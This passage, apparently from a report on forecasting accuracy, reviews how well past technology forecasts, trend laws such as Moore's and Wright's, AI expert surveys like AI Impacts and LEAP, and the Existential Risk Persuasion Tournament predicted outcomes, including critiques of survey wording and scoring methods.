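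The rule explains part of this low score. Gordon and Helmer found that if the median answer was $x$ years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two thirds of $x$ to five thirds of $x$. Even if that spread had matched the true uncertainty, only about a third of the events would have fallen inside Mullins's window. The forecasts of events that never happened are harder to excuse. Mullins classed 61 forecasts as expert judgement, all but one of them apparently from the RAND study, and could give a date of occurrence for only 22. The panels had given most of these events at least an even chance of happening by 1984 or 2000.

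### Four other checks

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge the list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers a larger collection of forecasts that their team had assembled for the US Defense Department. Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, applied the same approach in a 2018 study of 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior Army scientists grade forecasts about 2020 taken from 1990s publications, including a novel.

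| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45%; about 80% in computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Event came within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, at least ten years ahead | Same 30% rule, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35%; 37% for technology |
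| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | A tested system existed, was on sale or was in experimental use; partial credit allowed | "Quite high" by several measures |

These results are weak evidence of skill without a baseline. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, and some may have been obvious. Muehlhauser does find strong evidence of overconfidence, because Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list.

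Almost all the forecasts in these collections are also predictions that something will happen. Kott and Perconti mention an exception, a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted that nine developments would occur and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5% of the time.

### Why the hit rates differ

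Vague wording can cause a correct forecast to be marked wrong, as well as the reverse. Gordon and Helmer's description of 1984 mentions a light rocket-type weapon for soldiers. Mullins's researchers matched this with the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and marked the forecast as a failure because the weapon had appeared 42 years too early. But the weapons panel's original item described silent, plastic, match-lit projectiles, which doesn't sound much like a bazooka. Gordon and Helmer's description had left out the details that made the forecast checkable. They admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

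Judges can be lenient even when the wording is clear. On Albright's five-point scale, 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 3 meant it had not happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower, so it could pass even if half the judges gave it a 1 and the other half said it hadn't happened yet.

Bauman (2020) is even more generous in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND's website. The 1964 study forecast that people would breed intelligent animals for low-grade labour. Bauman concedes that animals don't do our housework, but adds that militaries were already training marine mammals to detect mines in 1964. Bauman also credits the study with predicting automated language translators, without considering whether they arrived on time. The article gives no hit rate because it doesn't count hits and misses, but a reader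 who saw only its examples would probably guess a rate far above 16%.

The 30% rule is stricter, but it is more lenient for distant forecasts than for near ones. The event must fall within a seven-year window for a ten-year forecast and a 19-year window for a 30-year forecast. Mullins calculates that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at 30 years. The real forecasts succeeded about a third of the time at every horizon, so she concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the ten-year forecasts beat random guessing by much more than the 30-year forecasts did. The calculation assumes that every event happens within 59 years, which overstates how often guesses would succeed, so the longest forecasts may contain more skill than this comparison suggests.

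Mullins's team extracted 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess but could establish what had happened for only 435. Of these, 152 succeeded, a hit rate of 35%. If the 326 forecasts with unknown outcomes all failed, the rate would be 20%, and if they all succeeded, it would be 63%. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the source documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they are not a fair sample of what experts were saying at the time.

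The same problem affects the finding, reported by Fye and colleagues and later by Mullins, that forecasters predict events too early as often as too late. Mullins could measure an error in years only if the event had happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis had no actual event date to compare against. Many of these events presumably still hadn't happened by 2018, and counting them would make the forecasters look too optimistic.

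Building a technology is usually easier than getting people to adopt it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to cover both. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Kott and Perconti left adoption out because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon in quantity. They counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system. This standard is reasonable for planning research, but it makes their result a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about what armies will use.

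Forecasters can also underestimate adoption. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of wireless telephony, whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. They knew that mobile phones would work but underestimated how many people would want one.

Forecasts about computing have repeatedly done better than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's judges rated forecasts about computers and communication much more highly than the rest. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data. Kott and Perconti also found large differences between forecasts about information technologies and those about technologies with physical effects. One possible reason is that computing hardware improved at an unusually steady rate, so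 anyone who extended the trend had a good chance of being right.

### Expert judgement against simple trends

Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert judgement. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, and the quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents with very different success rates, including 68% for one by NASA and 20% for one by the UN's food agency. The documents also covered different subjects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the document.

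Mullins also claims that every method beat random guessing, but her test only checks whether a method did significantly *worse* than a guesser with a 21% success rate. Expert judgement scored 17% after she removed outliers, which is not significantly worse than 21% but doesn't show that it beat guessing. The trend methods, models and scenarios clearly beat 21%.

The RAND study's population panel forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below what Gordon and Helmer got by extending past growth, because the panel expected birth control to spread. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have turned the 3.1 billion people of 1963 into about 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel's forecast. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected it to happen too soon.

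Moore's law is the best-known trend in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and forecast 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which roughly held for decades. Applied to technologies in general, Moore's law means that a technology improves by a constant percentage each year. Chip makers planned around the law, so it was probably partly self-fulfilling.

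Wright's law uses experience instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of making something falls as a power of the total number made:

$$C=C_0\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{-w}.$$

$X$ is cumulative output, $C$ is unit cost, and $C_0$ and $X_0$ are their starting values. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, and the learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls per doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, $w$ is about 0.32, and three doublings cut the cost to $0.8^3$, or 51%, of what it was. If a battery cost $100 when the industry had made a million of them, it should cost about $51 once the industry has made eight million.

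To predict when that will happen, a forecaster also has to predict output. If cumulative output doubles every three years, the eight-millionth battery comes after nine years and the cost falls by about 7% a year. A forecaster using Moore's law with that rate would get the same answer. The forecasts differ only if output starts to grow at a different rate. If sales stall, Wright's law implies that costs will almost stop falling, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the old rate. A good fit to Wright's law also doesn't prove that experience lowers costs, since lower costs raise sales too.

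Researchers who study energy technologies often ask specialists for a range and a best guess for a future cost, a method called expert elicitation. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021, *PNAS*) checked these forecasts, and forecasts from models that extended past cost trends, against the costs observed in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer. The experts' ranges were too narrow and contained the observed cost much less often than the models' ranges did.

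Both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think policy and market changes across the energy sector were a likely cause. The errors are therefore correlated, which limits how much can be concluded from them. The errors are still evidence against the idea that specialists who knew about the changes would adjust for them, because the experts had the chance to do so and their forecasts were further off than the models'.

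### Error bars on a trend

A trend line gives a single forecast, but a planner also needs to know how far off it could be. In a 2016 paper, *How predictable is technological progress?*, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond estimated this error by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks accumulate, so if the cost falls more than expected in one year, all later years start from a lower point.

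The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes and then extends it $\tau$ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. New shocks will arrive, which adds a variance of $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it comes from only $m$ noisy changes, and the forecast repeats that error every year. This adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. The total variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

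Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data, looks five years ahead, and knows that costs typically deviate from the trend by about 10% a year, so $K=0.1$. The variance is $0.01\times(5+2.5)=0.075$, and the standard deviation is 0.27. Two standard deviations are 0.55 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 1.7. If the trend gives a cost of $100, the range is about $58 to $173.

For a forecast 20 years ahead, the same data give a range of about $21 to $471, a factor of 4.7 either side of the central forecast. Two thirds of the variance at that point comes from uncertainty about the drift. More historical data would reduce that uncertainty, provided they come from the same trend. A forecaster who based the range on how closely past costs fit the trend line would make it far too narrow.

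Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at past dates. The errors were larger than the simple formula implies because shocks in consecutive years tend to be similar, so they extended the model to allow for this. In practice, $K$ also has to be estimated from the same few years of data, which alone raises the factor for a 95% range in the example from about 1.7 to 1.9.

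### Where trend rules fail

The formula accounts for ordinary chance variation around a trend that continues. If the trend stops holding, a forecast can miss by much more than the formula's range.

Sometimes the measure used in a forecast changes. Several forecasts in Mullins's collection concerned Gross National Product, a term she describes as obsolete since the 1990s, and others concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, so her researchers had to decide what would count as the same quantity. In chip making, names such as "3 nanometres" once referred to the size of a part of the transistor. They no longer match any physical length, so someone extending that series would be forecasting how companies label their products.

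A trend can also approach a ceiling. Ordinary solar cells with a single light-absorbing layer can't turn more than about a third of sunlight into electricity, and scores on an AI benchmark can't exceed 100%. Extending a straight line ignores such limits, but a forecaster who knows about one can use a curve that flattens. Ceilings that nobody has identified are much harder to allow for. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, while the number of transistors continued to grow.

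New methods can also make progress faster than a past trend predicts. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $9 million in mid-2007. At that rate, it would have been roughly $1.8 million in mid-2011. It was about $10,000, because laboratories had switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. A specialist who had seen the new machines had good reason to expect costs to fall faster than the trend, but would still have found it difficult to estimate how much faster, because the old data did not cover the new method.

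## Surveys that ask AI experts when milestones will arrive

Like the RAND panel that expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by 1990, many people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. In a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions, going back to the field's early days. More than a third said human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions, and that both resembled older predictions that had already proved wrong.

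The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the dataset did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. They could therefore have counted a journalist who relied on a professor's opinion as an expert, and an AI researcher who argued from trends in computing power as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found that researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and that futurists were about as optimistic as the first group.

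The resemblance to failed predictions doesn't depend on that column, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a prediction of "in twenty years" that was wrong in 1965 may turn out to be right when made in 2020. A bigger problem is that the dataset contains only people who chose to publish a date, and a researcher who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has little reason to publish one.

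### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveying everyone in a defined group can reduce this problem because it reaches people who would never have volunteered a date. Grace has led four such surveys. The first two went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and had almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results of the third, which added four more venues. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The figures given here for the fourth survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

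The last two columns show the year in which the respondents' combined probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Machines can do all tasks | Machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

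(Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. In 2024, AI Impacts analysed only 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake.)

Most of those invited did not answer, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that in 2023 the group tried to limit this problem by writing to every author whose address it could find, paying respondents, and sending many reminders. It also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially keen to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The response rate is also fairly normal for a mailing of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people.

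AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of it. Those who had studied there expected machines to be able to do every task sooner than other respondents did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The most important gap in the 2024 sample may be researchers at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think these researchers are underrepresented because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers see new systems months before anyone else, but we can't tell from the survey whether that would make their forecasts more accurate or just move the predicted dates earlier.

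Even with a perfect sample, the dates would only show what researchers believe. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

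The forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between is the obvious explanation, although AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. The date then moved another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If researchers had properly accounted for the evidence all along, their date should have been about as likely to move later as earlier, but all three revisions since 2016 moved it earlier. This is only weak evidence that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, because the two large revisions may both be reactions to the same run of surprisingly good language models.

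### Two questions with answers decades apart

AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so both sets of answers are forecasts of capability.

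Occupations are made up of tasks, so experts should expect machines to be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the forecast date for all occupations was later than the date for all tasks by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the questions' definitions and wording account for some of it.

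Earlier questions may also affect the answers. People who get the occupations version first estimate dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations. People who get the tasks version go straight to an abstract definition and may think of the tasks on which AI is already improving.

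Respondents also express their uncertainty in one of two ways. In the version that AI Impacts calls "fixed probabilities", they give the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In "fixed years", they give the probability that it will have happened after set numbers of years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. In 2016, the median respondent to the first version gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years. Those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 30%. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates for most other milestones.

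The organisers pool the answers to both versions to get the headline date. They turn each person's three answers into a smooth probability curve, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give the event an 80%, a 50% and a 5% chance of happening by 2042. The median is 50%, so 2042 is the 50% date if the organisers use medians. The mean is 45%, so averaging gives a later date. The headline date may therefore differ from the date the middle researcher would have given.

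In 2024, the difference in wording changed the forecast date by 56 years, almost three times the 19-year shift in the all-tasks date since 2016. Neither date alone shows what AI researchers think about full automation. Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly constant. Even so, the two questions produced conflicting trends for a while, as the occupations date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

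### Milestones that have come due

It is too early to score forecasts of full automation, but AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast in 2016 have passed. The table lists a few of these tasks, with the approximate year by which the 2016 respondents expected a 50% chance of success.

| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker |
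| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late. A leading research robot in 2022 folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | 2024 | Early. OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Early. ChatGPT could usually do this by 2023 |

If the 50% dates in a forecast are good, about half of the events should come early and half late, so one early event doesn't by itself count against the forecast. These four examples split roughly that way, but they are not a random sample, and the errors have a pattern. The two tasks that consist of writing text or code came about three years early, and the physical one came late. Someone who used the survey in 2016 to plan a writing product and a household robot would have expected the first too late and the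 second too early.

Nobody was responsible for deciding when a machine had met each description, either. The 2016 respondents also expected machines to match an amateur human translator by 2024 for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Whether machines did so depends on which languages and texts the judge picks, so a judge can easily be generous to the forecasters, as Albright's judges could be with Kahn and Wiener's list.

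Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines at least a 50% chance of doing each of three tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. That forecast will be almost impossible to fault, because if machines can't do every task by then, it gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and a 1% forecast would score only slightly better.

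### A panel with questions that resolve sooner

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started LEAP, a panel that answers new questions every month and is described in the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began with 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. An economist on the panel is a domain expert on questions about hiring but not on questions about coding benchmarks, so the "median expert" forecast is drawn from people with quite different knowledge.

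Many of the questions ask how people will use AI, a topic the AI Impacts surveys mostly leave out. According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters usually agree much more closely. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that when they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress.

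That post covers the panel's fourth wave, from late 2025, which asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low.

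The experts' forecast was off by about three problems, since the test set had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. When the panel answered, the best four models had each solved one of them, or about 7%. GPT-5.2 solved five, so a forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the experts' 14%. The reader also noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved.

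The miss fits a pattern, since the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Some panellists expected much faster progress, and a quarter of the superforecasters forecast a score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions, as the Good Judgment Project did to find its superforecasters, and see what they believe about other questions.

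LEAP's experts also forecast that the longest "80% time horizon" of any AI system would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. This means the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Most headlines about time horizons use a 50% success rate, which gives a considerably longer figure for the same system, so they can't be compared with this forecast.

Other forecasts from the same wave will take longer to check. The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies from 2026 through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Even if this forecast turns out to be right, we would still not know much about whether the experts understood the cause, because some panellists blamed AI for the low share of junior hires and others blamed the wider economy. The median expert also expected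 the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, while superforecasters forecast 86.

### A question about the panel, reported as a question about AI

One of LEAP's first questions was about the overall pace of AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030. The white paper and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

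The panellists had actually answered a different question. titotal, a blogger who examined the survey after another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the fault, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that, in 2030, "rapid" will be the panel's most common description of the progress made?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

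The institute asked the last of these questions, but described it in a footnote as the second and reported the results in the main text as answers to the first.

These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panellist believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

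$$0.23\times 0.90+0.77\times 0.20\approx 0.36.$$

If a researcher reports this 36% as her probability of rapid progress, it is too high by more than half.

When the question asks what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid", the best answer also depends on the scoring rule, and it can differ from the panellist's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she puts that probability at 23%, and expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. Under squared error, which the institute uses, she should give the probability-weighted average of those two percentages, which is again about 36%. Under absolute error she should give the median, which is 20% because she thinks slower progress is more likely.

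The error can also go the other way. If a panellist with the same view of her colleagues understood the question and answered 23%, her probability of rapid progress, $p$, was only about 4%, because the percentage she expected was $20+70p$. If she misread the question and gave her own probability, $p$ was 23%. Nobody knows how many panellists misread it. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what panellists were supposed to estimate. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread it.

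The institute corrected the wording after the criticism, and its white paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, argued that the mistake does not greatly affect the white paper's results because several pieces of evidence support each main finding. titotal accepts that the other results may well be valid, but considers this one of the most important of the 18 questions because few of the others ask about AI progress in general. People were also likely to quote the 23% figure without reading further.

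Bouchard has another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, which is earlier than some optimistic forecasters expect. A panellist who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow" as the closest match, so the question can't measure how many experts think all three scenarios are too fast. The descriptions may also have persuaded some panellists that the slow scenario was a cautious baseline.

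### Scoring forecasts by other people's judgements

The institute chose this awkward question because it can count a panel's votes, whereas nobody could score a plain probability if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid. Karger also argued that the question separates a panellist's own views from those of the group. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still earn a good score by predicting what more reasonable colleagues will say. Asking about other people's opinions may also encourage honesty, because respondents don't have to state an embarrassing view as their own.

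titotal replies that a single number can't separate these views. One panellist might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another might think that rapid progress is almost impossible but that the panel will vote more or less at random. titotal would ask directly for the probability of each scenario, even though nobody can score the answer, and then add questions about how the panel will vote that can be scored.

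For some questions, no later vote can help either, because the answer will arrive too late or not at all. In 2021 Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed a method for these cases called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question without communicating. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and gets a score as soon as everyone has answered. If $m$ is the other group's median and a forecaster states $p$, her expected penalty is

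$$E[(p-m)^2]=(p-E[m])^2+\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

She can't affect the second term, so she does best by stating what she expects the others to say. The hope is that this will be close to her own view, because if the others are intelligent, well informed and working hard, the best way to predict their conclusion is often to work out the right answer. Karger, Monrad and the two psychologists tested this on questions whose answers later became known, and found that people with reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored on the actual outcomes. They also used the method to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can observe directly because a country can't both adopt a policy and not adopt it.

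Reciprocal scoring works less well when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased model and thinks there is a 60% chance that some system will pass a certain test this year. She expects the other group's median to be 20%, because they haven't seen the model. The method rewards her for saying 20%, so the organisers don't get her better-informed estimate. This is a serious drawback for forecasts about AI, because AI companies often know about new systems months before the public.

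Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that both groups share. If the institute had divided LEAP's experts into two groups and used reciprocal scoring for the LiveCodeBench question, an expert who said 14% would probably have scored very well, and one who said 33% poorly. Agreement between the groups would have shown that the forecast was stable among such people, but not that it was right. The earlier test on questions that resolved is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the incentive can work on ordinary questions, where skilled forecasters share useful evidence. But nobody has been able to run the same test on questions about AI decades from now.

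LEAP's vote in 2030 is a better check, because the voters will have seen what happened. If AI has transformed most workplaces by then, a panel that expected slow progress in 2025 will probably acknowledge the change. The vote will be least reliable if progress falls between two scenarios, or if the panellists who stay until 2030 have different views from those who leave. A bad score will also be hard to interpret, because the forecaster may have misjudged either AI or how her colleagues would vote.

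The Forecasting Research Institute used panel agreement again in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the definition, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If the panellists do agree, the median expert puts the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Because these dates assume that agreement comes, a forecaster who gave both of the median expert's numbers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at $0.8\times 0.5$, or 40%, and her unconditional 50% date would be later.

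## Domain experts and superforecasters on the same questions, 2022 to 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI in 2022, before LEAP did so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores both groups' forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by the middle of that year.

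### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the others on biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. Most of the questions concerned threats to humanity, some as far off as 2100. The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good predictions that both groups could agree on, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

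Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the dangers of new technology, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

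The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Questions about 2050 or 2100 won't resolve in time to pay anyone, so the organisers judged those forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views. One superforecaster later recalled that the discussions had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, partly because they were spread over 59 questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

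Discussion didn't always bring people within a group closer to agreement either. Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* looks at a question about when a single system would pass several demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

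The full tournament had 172 questions, a total that probably counts each target date separately. The 38 that have resolved cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

### Too little progress expected in AI, too much in climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of the accuracy report, gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are benchmark scores that AI systems had reached by June 2025, on MMLU, MATH (competition math problems) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

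| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Participants gave quantiles for questions about quantities, so the first three rows presumably show the probability of a score at least as high as the one reached.

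The AI experts underestimated progress on all four questions, with every result coming in above their median score or before their median date. But outcomes to which they had given probabilities of 43.5% and 25% were not great surprises to them, so Vox's article on these results, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), was too harsh on them in adding "They were all wrong" to its headline. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a probability of only about 2.3%.

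The comparison between the Olympiad forecasts also depends heavily on the scoring rule. On the Brier scale, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, so both forecasts look very poor and the experts' looks only slightly better. Their log scores, 3.8 and 2.5, differ considerably.

Both groups also expected spending on AI to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training runs with estimates by Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year, and the experts, who here include specialists in other risks, expected 6% to 20%. Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Over eight years, 11% annual growth multiplies spending by 2.3, while Epoch's range multiplies it by 10 to 180. *Summary of posts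 on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the tournament's forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was wrong well before that year ended, and that the price of computing power had also moved outside the forecasters' 90% interval.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the climate experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

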